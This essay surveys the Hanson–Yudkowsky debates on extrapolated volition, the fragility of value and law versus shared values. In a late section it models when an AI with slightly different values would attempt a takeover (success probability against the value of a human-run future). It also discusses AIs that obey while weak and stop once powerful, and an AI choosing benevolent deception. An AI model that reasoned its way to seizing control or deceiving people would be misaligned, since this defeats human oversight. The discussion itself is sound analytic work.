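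| "extrapolated as we wish", "interpreted as we wish" | Let people's wishes govern the method too | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky thought the AI should be much quicker to veto something than to order it. An 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

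Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. Its first big task would be to find out what people, extrapolated in this way, would want in its place. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. He hoped this would spare the programmers from having to get everything right the first time.

A fixed list of principles would give no such second chance, and it would leave things out. Yudkowsky pictured human values as a sum of many components:

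U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Programmers who give an AI ten commandments might, with luck, transfer rough versions of the first ten of the 245 components. The AI would ignore the other 235. It might, for instance, protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. The number 245 is illustrative, but Yudkowsky did think human psychology has hundreds of drives.

Yudkowsky thought a good future was guaranteed to horrify people, because things would get better, and he did not intend this as a plan to preserve the values of 2004. He imagined Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Slaveholders would be appalled, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He wanted the AI to discover which normal practices of the present are comparable to slavery. His possible examples were keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He considered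 having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but worried that this would give the past a veto over the future.

Both men expected later values to shock people today, but they disagreed about what should produce the changes. Yudkowsky wanted people's values to change in ways they would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer. In Hanson's account, values spread if they help their holders compete, whether or not anyone would endorse them on reflection. The two processes can lead to the same values, as they might if a more tolerant society also attracts more talent, but nothing in Hanson's account ensures that they will.

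Later critics have doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal makes moral disagreements look like the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticizes the idea that there is one coherent set of underlying values for people to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming that it leads to a single coherent endpoint.

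The 2004 paper is more cautious than these criticisms suggest. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to discover, and he did not mind if there were several acceptable endpoints. But the critics have identified a real problem. If thoughtful, well-informed people would still disagree about most things, an AI that acts only on strong agreement will do very little, and someone else may then build one that acts without it.

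*Position* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some benevolent deception. The paper would make honesty and lawfulness fixed limits that no extrapolated wish can override. This would be safer if the AI extrapolates badly, but it also brings back a short list of principles chosen by the builders, which Yudkowsky had been trying to avoid.

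He treated his own version as provisional. He wrote in the paper that it had gone out of date within two days and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. In December 2008 he was still referring people to the paper.

### Whose love is it?

Hanson did not think this abstraction changed the basic situation. A man can love Suzy, he wrote in a comment on the 11 December post, or he can love kind, pretty, funny women in general. He can also love whichever woman is picked by a panel of judges, or by a judging process that an AI designed. "But even very meta loves are loves," he wrote, using "meta" for a preference about how to choose rather than what to choose. In his view, an AI that follows the result of a process that considers everybody's wants still has the love that Yudkowsky decided to give it. Hanson granted that this might be a superior love, but he expected many people to resent living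 under it and to see the attempt to build such an AI as an act of war.

Yudkowsky replied that "love" suggests wanting something directly, as he might want a cookie. He did not want everyone's considered wishes to come true in that way, but had chosen that goal in an attempt to be fair. He argued that a person who chooses to split a pie three ways behaves better than one who grabs all of it, even though splitting it shows a preference for fairness. He added that, by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* objected to the example, pointing out that Washington had personally crushed a rebellion of farmers who resisted paying the new government's debts.

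The pie came from Yudkowsky (2008), *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue posted in July in which three people find a pie in a forest and cannot agree how to share it. Yancy wants equal shares, Zaire wants half, and Xannon wants to combine everyone's ideas of fairness. Readers soon found cases in which equal shares look wrong. One imagined that all three have been poisoned and the only antidote is a whole pie. Another pointed out that nobody thinks it fair to give every person on the planet the same amount of insulin.

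A third reader asked why Zaire doesn't split in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge again. Zaire cannot do that, but an em could do something similar by copying itself before the shares are counted. Any procedure that gives everyone an equal say therefore needs a rule about who counts, and that rule will favor somebody. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of humans alive and using their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include chimpanzees and others. This would stop anyone from gaining influence by copying themselves at the start, but the programmers would still have chosen who counted first.

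The pie example is a good answer to the complaint that a procedure for consulting everyone is just one more personal taste, because some choices are much fairer than others, even if somebody has to make them. Yudkowsky did not need to deny that consulting everyone was a choice, and in 2004 he had written that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

Hanson's other point, that people would see the project as an act of war, still holds, since they might do so however fair it was. If one of three hungry strangers picks up the pie and a knife, the others have reason to worry before they see the slices. People would have more reason to worry about an AI, because few of them would be able to check its code.

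Yudkowsky had tried to give rival builders less to fight about. In a comment to Hanson on "Total Tech Wars", he argued that AI projects that all planned to consult humanity could cooperate far more easily than one project set on libertarianism and another on social democracy. The 2004 paper applies this argument to an extreme case, in which al-Qaeda programmers are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and careful enough to fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would not do it. But they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions and include everyone in the extrapolation, since he would want them to do the same.

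This bargain works for builders who are afraid of being wrong. A group that is certain it is right has no reason to accept it, and Yudkowsky left such groups out of his argument. He said he did not know whether even the cautious builders would find something to fight over. The bargain also doesn't cover the people Hanson was talking about, most of whom would not be building an AI.

### Unlimited power and the ring

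On 15 December Yudkowsky turned the accusation back on Hanson in a post called "Not Taking Over the World". He asked what Hanson could do with unlimited power, if somebody granted it to him, that would not count as taking over the world.

Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing with such power is also a choice, because someone who could cure every sick person and does not has chosen that they will stay sick. He did not press this very hard. He agreed that people who do not trust themselves with the power are right to leave it alone, but he thought there were better things to do with it. He also agreed that calling such restraint a takeover stretches the term.

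He then removed, one at a time, the usual excuses that let a holder of unlimited power avoid saying what would actually be good. The holder cannot claim to need to monitor or crush opponents, because they are no threat. The holder also cannot say that any AI will follow its own interests and merely trade with humanity, because this AI could be a device with no feelings or interests. A law that protects everybody's freedom must normally also protect the freedom of "Fred the Deranged" to give himself electric shocks all day, but unlimited power can protect everyone except Fred. The holder is not even bound by the known laws of physics.

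Asking for more of everything is not enough either, because someone who can create a quadrillion people can create a quintillion, and so must decide what makes a single life worth living. Yudkowsky said this kind of exercise had changed his own mind. He used to think people should become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. When he imagined infinite computing power, he realized that a mind could always grow larger, and only then did he start to ask how fast it would be good for a mind to grow.

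He also ruled out handing the decision to others as a way to escape responsibility, since the holder would have chosen that too. This bears on Hanson's objection about love, because if consulting everyone is still one person's choice, then so is leaving the world as it is. The fact that someone chose cannot show that only one of them is an imposition.

Hanson answered with a different story, borrowed from Tolkien. The one ring of power sits on a pedestal, a dozen people of all races stand around it, and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. If no deal were possible and someone else was about to take the ring, Hanson said he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use the power better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think carefully, choose advisers and listen to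 them. He added that people tend to overestimate how likely this story is because it is very dramatic.

The story restored the rivals that Yudkowsky had removed, and it mostly explains when Hanson would take power. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, and that taking advice was "still something of an evasion". He argued that Hanson must have some opinion about what to change, since Hanson seemed dissatisfied with his plan.

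Hanson replied that he had not meant to express dissatisfaction with it. He wrote that someone should be working on such plans "even if the chances of it ...", and he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. His only objection was that if enough people overestimated the chance of this scenario, it would take too much attention from other important ones. He said he felt the same about global warming, which he considered real and worth attention but too prominent compared with other future issues.

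This was a large concession, because Hanson had called the project something like a declaration of war. He now approved of planning for it and said he would seize the ring himself in the right circumstances. He kept his estimate of the odds, and with it his view of how many people should spend time on the problem. In practice, the problem does not seem to have been getting too much attention. In 2004 Yudkowsky knew of at most one AI project that took the necessary moral caution, presumably his own.

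Out of curiosity, Yudkowsky tried once more and asked what Hanson would recommend if his colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen, acquired the ring and asked him to join a circle of advisers. Hanson answered "No sudden moves" and recommended thinking carefully before doing anything. He could not say what he would conclude, he added, because if he already knew, he would not need to think. He asked whether Yudkowsky could put off working on the problem until it appeared, since answering an unlikely problem in advance took a great deal of effort.

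Hanson's advice was closer to Yudkowsky's plan than either man remarked. Both declined to specify what the future should contain and wanted to leave the question to people who knew more and had thought longer. Hanson would have relied on a few chosen advisers, and Yudkowsky on a prediction of what all of humanity would say. But a person who picks up a ring can stop and think afterwards, while on Yudkowsky's account an AI cannot be relied on to do that, because its values may freeze before anybody has finished thinking. Someone would first have to design an AI that waits for the answer, which was much of the work Hanson hoped to put off.

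## The "Value is Fragile" essay and the replies to it

In December 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson to name something good that would exist in a future where almost nobody wanted it for its own sake, and Hanson named nothing. Yudkowsky published his own answer, *Value is Fragile*, on 29 January 2009. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail, along with "metamorals", roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

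Yudkowsky said that the essay's main claim relied on more of his earlier writing than any other statement he could pick. To defend it fully, he would have had to go back through 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias, so he mostly stated the conclusion and pointed towards the reasons.

### From brains to paperclips

The argument starts from the premise of Yudkowsky's December challenge to Hanson, that good things seldom come about unless some mind wants them. The essay adds that these wants exist physically, in particular brains. Even someone who wants to improve on human morals needs an idea of what would count as an improvement, and that idea is also in a human brain.

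Yudkowsky argued that other minds need not share these values, even a useful one such as boredom, because a mind can get the benefits of trying new things without disliking repetition. As an invented example, suppose a diner has 1,000 dinners left in a city full of restaurants. An efficient diner might try thirty restaurants, decide that a better one would be too hard to find, and eat the other 970 dinners at the best of the thirty. Most people would be sick of that restaurant within a month. Natural selection favored ancestors who explored, and left their descendants wanting novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the same accident in most other minds.

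An AI's intelligence would not lead it to correct the omission because, as Bostrom had argued in 2003, a mind with a clear goal has a reason to protect that goal.

Yudkowsky then claimed that losing any one of several components of human value would ruin the future, though he did not think every loss would. He argued that a powerful optimizer would repeatedly put its resources into the best option it had found, changing even the things it ignored. Once the last minds that wanted the missing component were gone, nobody would try to restore it.

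One commenter questioned whether the details of human values matter this much, citing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its method of scoring positions had 8,000 parts, but a programmer who lost them could work out replacements from the goal of winning at chess. The commenter thought human values were just implementation details too. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed the 8,000 parts for their own sake, they would have been its real goals, and it would have had no reason to care what its programmers wanted. This reply seems right about people. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but few people would give up friendship for a more efficient way to copy their genes.

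### Three minds with one thing missing

To show that some components are indispensable, Yudkowsky described three imaginary minds that have nearly everything humans value.

One of these minds lacks only boredom, so it replays a single superb experience until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him to some extent.

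The examples separate things that usually come together. A person who falls in love normally gets the feeling, the partner and some everyday disagreements, and may never have had to ask which of these matters most.

Yudkowsky's examples are not equally convincing. Most people would see little point in a universe where nobody feels anything. A perfect hour repeated forever is a harder case because somebody is enjoying it, and one reader told Yudkowsky they did not accept it. Another reader found a silent world of ruins beautiful even with no one left to see it, but said the beauty lay in people being able to imagine such a world now, which rather supports Yudkowsky's argument.

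Wei Dai, a frequent commenter, thought some human values could safely be given up. Dai called the taste for salt and sugar an accident of history and would have replaced it with something more exotic without much hesitation. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he had not said that every value was vital. But his only test for which values were vital was to imagine a universe without each one and judge how bad it looked.

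### The reader who welcomes alien values

Yudkowsky expected some readers to find this narrow-minded and to ask why anyone should object to a galaxy full of beings who are nothing like humans but find great value in their own goals. He had grown up on science fiction in which villains enslave aliens for not looking human and the heroes know better, and he said he once believed those books. He still had no objection to strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and live lives he could never understand, and he thought the future would look like that "if things go right".

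He replied that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value. People who call themselves cosmopolitan have set aside the goals that look obviously human, but they still want the aliens to be conscious, to enjoy themselves, to learn things and to choose freely. They picture interesting aliens because of their own values. They rarely imagine a machine with no feelings that would turn every planet into paperclips and have no interest in meeting other kinds of mind.

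In a later discussion of the essay, a reader added that someone who valued a paperclip maximizer as a remarkable mind could still have good reason to stop it, because it would fill the universe with paperclips rather than other remarkable minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to be content with any future, since most such people would object to the paperclips. It leaves open how often minds without human ancestors would be curious or sociable, or feel anything, which Hanson asked about in the comments.

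### Was the universe lucky?

Hanson wrote that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with "this his grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values, or whether such values were unlikely only at the stage after ours. If a blind process had produced good values without much luck, perhaps another process could do so again. Yudkowsky seemed to owe an explanation for the enormous fluke if one had been needed.

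Yudkowsky referred Hanson to *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, an earlier post about how a mindless universe came to contain minds capable of love. In it, he wrote that natural selection is cruel and stupid, and that genes succeed by becoming more common than their rivals. He had called the emergence of love from this process a "moral miracle", but he told Hanson that it was not really a miracle, because people use human values to judge the path that led to those values. The idea reminded one reader of Douglas Adams's puddle, which marvels at how well its hole fits it.

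Any species that ended up with values would probably think its own history fortunate, which explains the apparent luck. But this does not show how much the next minds would share with us. Yudkowsky came closer to answering that question by estimating how likely other minds were to have three human traits. The maximizer he had in mind either developed from self-improving code or was built by careless programmers and then rapidly became much more capable.

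| Trait | Evolved aliens | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that demands a steady trickle of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humor | Low | Low |

He thought evolved aliens would probably feel pleasure and pain because natural selection can more easily produce learning from reward than planning based on consequences. A reader complained that Yudkowsky had said what he thought but not why, and could not see what a sense of humor had to do with whether a civilization was complex and interesting.

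The ratings are milder than the essay. If evolved aliens are likely to feel pleasure and have a fair chance of getting bored, a galaxy that inherits nothing from humanity might still contain much that humans would value. The essay's strongest claim would then apply mainly to machines, and would depend on how much they differ from anything that evolved.

### One winner or many

Several commenters agreed that a badly chosen goal would make a dull universe if one mind pursued it relentlessly, but doubted that one mind would be able to. One pointed out that this would require a singleton to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Another thought the argument applied fully only to a sudden takeoff, and called this the key disagreement. Dai sorted human values into categories and expected only one category to survive without special effort if a sudden takeoff produced a singleton.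 Dai thought many more would survive naturally in other futures.

A reader replied to Dai that the survival of many values is not reassuring if an indispensable one dies out. Competing minds might keep accurate beliefs but lose enjoyment, like the traders who care only about profit.

A commenter named Jordan imagined a few paperclip maximizers in different galaxies, each with a slightly different definition of a paperclip, and thought the result might be quite interesting. Jordan still sided with humans against the paperclips.

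The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to this problem in August 2024. He noticed that people often expect a future with many powerful AIs to be less bleak than a future with one, even if none of the AIs shares their values, but he had not found a strong argument for this. If several AIs divide up the universe and each fills its share with a different object, the result is a mixture of, for example, paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. He thought that minds that constantly interact might produce something healthier than minds with separate territories, but he wanted an explanation of how.

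### How much survives when one part is missing

Whether losing one component ruins everything also depends on how the components combine. Suppose, for illustration, that an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y. If it values only x, it spends all 100 on x.

If the true value of a division is √x + √y, each good is worth having without the other. The best division is 50 of each:

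√50 + √50 ≈ 14.1

The optimizer achieves √100 + √0 = 10, or about 71% of the best outcome.

If the true value is √(xy), each good is worthless without the other. An even split is still best and is worth 50, but the optimizer makes the same mistake as before and achieves √(100 × 0) = 0.

An optimizer can also include both goods and weigh them wrongly:

| What the optimizer maximizes | Its division (x, y) | If true value is √x + √y | If true value is √(xy) |
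|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 50, 50 | 14.1 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| x^0.9 × y^0.1 | 90, 10 | 12.6 (89%) | 30 (60%) |
| x + 0.9y | 100, 0 | 10 (71%) | 0 |
| x alone | 100, 0 | 10 (71%) | 0 |

The optimizer that maximizes x + 0.9y gives y nearly the right weight, but it treats x and y as interchangeable, so it puts no resources into y while it can still get more x. The one that maximizes x^0.9 × y^0.1 gives y much less weight but does far better, because its product is zero without some y. So a goal can be nearly right about how much each thing matters and still produce a world with nothing of value in it.

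In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky had pictured human values as a sum of 245 components. If each component's value were the square root of the resources spent on it, an optimizer that left out one of the 245 would still achieve 99.8% of the best outcome, and one that included only ten would achieve 20%. A plain sum like this is not very fragile. The fragility thesis needs at least a few components that multiply the value of the others instead of adding to it. Consciousness is the most plausible one, because the pleasures of a life may add up but may have no value if nobody feels them.

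Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, used an even stricter rule in *On the fragility of values*. He defined a good utility function U as the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world's score is that of its lowest component. He then defined V as the same function without autonomy. An AI that maximizes V does nothing to raise autonomy above zero, so its world scores zero on U no matter how much friendship it contains.

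Armstrong also showed that a different kind of mistake does little harm. Suppose the AI maximizes U + W, where W is an error that always lies between 0 and 1. Call the world it chooses A, and the world that is best by U alone B. Because the AI chose A:

U(A) + W(A) ≥ U(B) + W(B)

U(A) ≥ U(B) − [W(A) − W(B)] ≥ U(B) − 1

The mistake lowers U by at most one unit, which is trivial if a good world scores in the hundreds. Armstrong concluded that values are fragile while someone is defining them but reasonably robust once the definition is complete. Leaving out autonomy is a small change to the definition, but U and V give completely different scores to a world without autonomy.

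A critic objected that people can produce plenty of something without aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that most things are not by-products, since industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist. Another reader objected to Armstrong's rule of taking the minimum, because an AI following it might refuse to make 999 good things a thousand times better if the remaining one would get 0.001% worse. The reader argued that people accept much worse trade-offs whenever they take a job, so the rule makes human values look more fragile than they are.

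A later commenter on Armstrong's post argued that only a process can be fragile, and that values are not a process. In the commenter's example, people will probably get a 12-digit phone number wrong if they hear it once and write it down from memory, but will probably get it right if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections. The commenter argued that loading a complete set of values into an AI in one attempt is similarly fragile, whereas training involves correcting errors along the way and gives most human children good enough ethics. The commenter admitted that training has a drawback, which is that nobody can read a trained system's goals from its code.

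This describes modern AI development better than programmers writing out a utility function does. But it works only while people can still correct the AI. If an AI becomes too powerful to correct before people have finished correcting its values, it keeps whatever values it has by then. Yudkowsky had this danger in mind when he wrote that nothing would be left to bring the lost values back.

### Aliens who are neither human nor worthless

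The day after he published the essay, Yudkowsky began posting a science fiction story, *Three Worlds Collide*, which he finished on 6 February. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, the attempt to explain what moral claims are without going beyond the natural world. In the story, a human starship investigating an exploded star meets two alien species whose values have no connection with ours.

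The Babyeaters are crystalline creatures who have about a hundred children each and eat almost all of them. The children can talk, and they protest while being eaten. The custom began when tribes had more young than they could feed and punished any parent who hid a child. When the Babyeaters later became able to limit births, they chose not to, because by then they believed that eating children was good, and their word for "good" means eating children. They also have honor, friendship, science and literature, and they no longer fight wars among themselves.

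The other aliens, the Superhappies, share thoughts through sex, live for pleasure and find other creatures' suffering unbearable. They are far more advanced than the other two species, and in *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth installment, they propose that all three change their values. Babyeaters would eat their children only before they became conscious. Humans would give up physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humor, seek more complex pleasures and make art that humans like. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also start eating infants that were not yet conscious.

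Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Superhappies' plan goes ahead. In the other, members of the human crew kill fifteen billion people by blowing up an inhabited star system to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

A reader of the essay thought the story contradicted it, since neither alien species had inherited anything from human morals, yet the humans in the story cared what happened to the Babyeater children. Another commenter replied that the aliens stood for disagreements among humans, and that the story was no more about real aliens than the fable of the scorpion and the frog is about real frogs. Yudkowsky didn't really need that defense, because he had already given evolved aliens decent odds of feeling pleasure and wanting novelty. He could consistently believe that evolution might produce Superhappies while a careless AI project would produce paperclips, but then the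 essay should not have said "any Future".

The Superhappies' offer also illustrates the difference between a worthless future and one that people would hate. Humans who never felt pain or embarrassment would still be conscious, love one another and learn new things. But one of the ship's officers says the change would make them "something inhuman", and the crew kills billions to prevent it. Some readers disagreed with that choice, including one who preferred the Superhappy ending and remarked that the internet has no physical pain and "seems to work just fine".

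In a comment on the last installment, Hanson (2009) responded mostly to the use of fiction. He said that Yudkowsky should clearly consider writing more of it, but that he did not see how it would help people overcome their biases. He argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He preferred to read explicit arguments by professional philosophers.

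Three days later, in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, Yudkowsky answered that he had set out explicit arguments before publishing the story and had made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. Hanson was not persuaded, and recommended academic philosophy for its "low-sneak ways to argue about values". Yudkowsky thought some moral arguments need experience as well as statements. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made readers feel what it was like for a slave to lose a child, and he considered that a valid argument against slavery, not just an effective one. He also thought abstract arguments were easier to abuse, because anyone can write that slavery is good for the slave, but it is hard to write a believable story in which it is. He conceded that fiction can bypass readers' critical judgment.

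Hanson's complaint could also apply to the essay, although he did not apply it there. The essay's descriptions of three minds, each with one thing missing, are very short stories, and the reader's dismay at them is most of the evidence that the missing thing is indispensable. Hanson did not address in his comment whether a Superhappy world would be good. That question would have been a useful test of how much change in values he could accept.

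### How a human future would look to the AI

Carlsmith restated the thesis as a claim about any two minds. In his version, if their values differ slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be worth little to the other. This might also apply to two humans. He treated it as a separate question whether minds with slightly different values would come to agree if they reflected for long enough.

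Carlsmith suspected that paperclips make the thesis look more obvious than it is, because a wish for paperclips is much more than slightly different from human values. He suggested thinking instead of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. In everyday situations it would act much like an AI that understood them properly. Very hard optimization might make the two diverge, as it did with x and y above, but he thought it was an open question how hard the optimization would have to be. He was also unsure that every powerful AI would optimize that hard.

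The restated thesis applies in both directions, so an AI with values slightly different from ours might find a future run by humans nearly worthless. Carlsmith argued that this matters most when taking over would be difficult. If an AI can take over easily, and by many routes, it might do so to gain the last 1% of what it wants, even if it expected to get the other 99% from a human-run world.

If the attempt might fail, the AI has more to lose. As an illustration, suppose it gives a successful takeover a value of 1, a failed one 0 and a human-run future h, and has no other scruples. With a probability p of success, it gains by trying only if:

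p > h

An AI that puts the value of the human future, h, at 0.99 needs better than a 99% chance of winning. If fragility is true and h is 0.01, a 2% chance is enough. Carlsmith suggested that credible commitments to share power could make such an AI less desperate. The 2009 essay had considered only what humans would think of the AI's universe.

### Understanding values and wanting them

Language models led to a new dispute about what the thesis had meant. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a participant on LessWrong argued that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and could say which was which in plain words, so developers could use its answers as a rough version of the human utility function. According to the participant, writers at MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to produce, partly because human values are complex, and should therefore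 become somewhat more optimistic. The participant did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it described.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of criticism in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older post on a related theme. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the post as claiming that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said the post was about how much information those values contain, and so how much somebody has to get right before an AI will want the same things.

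The 2009 essay mostly supports Yudkowsky. In it he rejected the idea that a superintelligence would notice its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He would have had little reason to discuss that idea if he had expected the machine not to know what people like. But he also described minds that hold "almost the whole specification" of human value and lack one part. A model that can supply the missing part when someone asks makes that omission easier to avoid.

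Other participants doubted that GPT-4's judgment would be reliable in situations far from everyday life, such as choosing between designs for a utopia. The first participant replied that few humans could do that well either, and that an AI with ordinary morals would not rush into building one. Another worry was that a stronger AI, told to do whatever the language model approved of, might find some bizarre state of the world that the model happened to rate highly. Intense optimization would then exploit the model's blind spots, even if nobody had left anything out on purpose.

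*Varieties of Doom* also predicts that AIs will understand what people mean by their goals before they become superintelligent, and presents this as a disagreement with Bostrom's 2014 book. But in the passage it quotes, Bostrom already grants that an AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant".

By 2025 Yudkowsky was placing less emphasis on the danger of leaving out a single component of human value. In passages that Hanson quotes from Yudkowsky's book with Soares, the two predict that AI companies will get systems that want "weird and surprising stuff", with little connection to what the companies trained them to do. They compare this to people enjoying sucralose, a sweetener that does not feed them. An AI that obeys while it is weak might likewise invent its own substitute for obedience once it has the power to. The AI in the 2025 book shares almost no values with humans,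 whereas the minds in the 2009 essay shared almost all of them. Such an AI would be a disaster even if AIs with nearly human values turned out to be harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubted that such an AI would be happy once humans were gone, though they thought a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully built it to. Hanson thought joy and happiness would probably be common among minds. He also doubted that training tells us nothing about what a system will want later, or that people can influence AIs only at the beginning. People might instead keep responding to what AIs do for a long time, rewarding the behavior they like, as in the phone-number analogy. He also argued that, by the book's reasoning, we would have to condemn any descendants who changed, including human ones.

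Readers of Hanson's post disagreed about how predictable the surprises are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sucralose was foreseeable, because animals evolve rough detectors for things that are good for them, and something new that resembles those things will set the detectors off. If so, developers might be able to predict how a given kind of training will go wrong. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way.

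## Hanson's case for relying on law instead of shared values

In October 2009 Hanson argued in "Prefer Law To Values" that law should be the main concern, because people might live safely beside an AI that obeys the law even if nobody can give it exactly the right values.

Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would ideally want. Most wanted robots that would stay lower in status than people: short, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Most of the roughly two dozen experts at a workshop that autumn would accept robots with high status and vast abilities, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had missed the main issue too.

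### Choosing a country

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. He thought they would want to know some people there, find buyers for their skills, pay low prices for things they like and not have to fear thieves or murderers. He doubted that they would look for a place where the people are short and sickly, or choose by comparing nations' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Retirees would worry less about selling their skills, but the rest would still matter to them.

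Hanson argued that the immigrants a country admits and the robots it builds should be capable and law-abiding, and that what else they want should matter only a little. Newcomers who share your tastes will crowd your favorite hiking trails, but they will also bring more of the food you like to local shops. He acknowledged that a large group of newcomers could pose bigger dangers, since they might vote to overturn the law under which you prosper, or revolt if they were very unhappy.

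Hanson expected this to hold in two eras. At first, robots would not be vastly more capable than people, so people would want them as productive partners. Later, robots would be far more capable and people would have little to sell them, so people would live like retirees abroad, on their savings. Hanson thought that if the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, this "retirement income" would buy people a comfortable but not central place in a very rich universe. He later expressed a similar hope in his book about ems. A 2016 review on Econlib called his argument much weaker than it looks.

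The comparison with emigrating takes shared basic values for granted. Someone moving from Norway to Portugal doesn't check whether the Portuguese care if children die, because people in all countries do. Hanson also concludes only that people need not care much what robots want if the robots get it mainly through trade. One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would obey the law only while obedience produced more paperclips than theft. Another reader asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law should not also give them other good values.

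Even a perfect law protects only what people own. If Yudkowsky was right about the fragility of value, every human could live in comfort while robots filled the rest of the universe with worthless things. Hanson's post is about whether people would be safe, so someone could agree with all of it and still think most of the future would be wasted.

### Who would keep the old law?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in December 2008 about whether to rely on law or shared values. "Two Visions Of Heritage", the post in which Hanson predicted that values would keep changing, also explains why he expected a few "ancients" to keep some property. He wrote that one could imagine a few consortia owning every word and charging people to use it, but that nobody would enforce such a system. A law that gave most future income to a few ancients would fail for the same reason. More limited rights, such as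 rights to land or sunlight, would probably last because future people would need them to keep the peace among themselves. These rights would give even unproductive ancients a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty to survive on.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe how the unfair system would end, including what exactly a poor majority of AIs would think and how they would replace the law they had inherited. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. The question is awkward for him because AIs that can throw out a law giving the ancients 90% of everything can presumably throw out one giving them 0.1%.

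But they might not want to. Suppose overturning property law would cost the AIs 2% of all income, because of fighting and lost trust. They would gain from doing so if the ancients held 90% of income, but not if the ancients held 0.1%. The ancients would then be safe because they own so little.

Yudkowsky expected that excluding humans from the legal system would cost AIs little. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argued that selfish humans need a lot of policing because their attention is limited and they cannot see into one another's minds, whereas an AI could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He therefore thought that even AIs advancing side by side would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Hanson replied that economists' models could already include minds that improve themselves,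 but he did not take up the point about legal systems. That point matters to his case because, if AIs could exclude humans through an orderly change of rules, the disruption might cost less than even 0.1% of income.

### Robots as foreigners

In April 2010 Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. The paper was about the singularity, by which Chalmers meant a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. He warned that an AI could be disastrous without wanting to hurt anyone. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he argued, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

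Hanson called this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He could think of three reasons to fear robots with different values, and all three also applied to foreigners.

The oldest is fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably the safest choice. Since then people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which let them deal with others who look, talk and act differently. Each side needs to know what behavior to expect from the other and to speak a language the other can translate, but they do not need to share values.

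People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them. Hanson gave the example of a family a century earlier that had a strong inherited preference for working with horses. If its members foresaw the car, they could expect their wages to fall behind other people's. The horses did far worse, since most could no longer earn enough to cover the cost of keeping them alive. Hanson thought people could protect their descendants from the horses' fate with modest savings and secure property rights.

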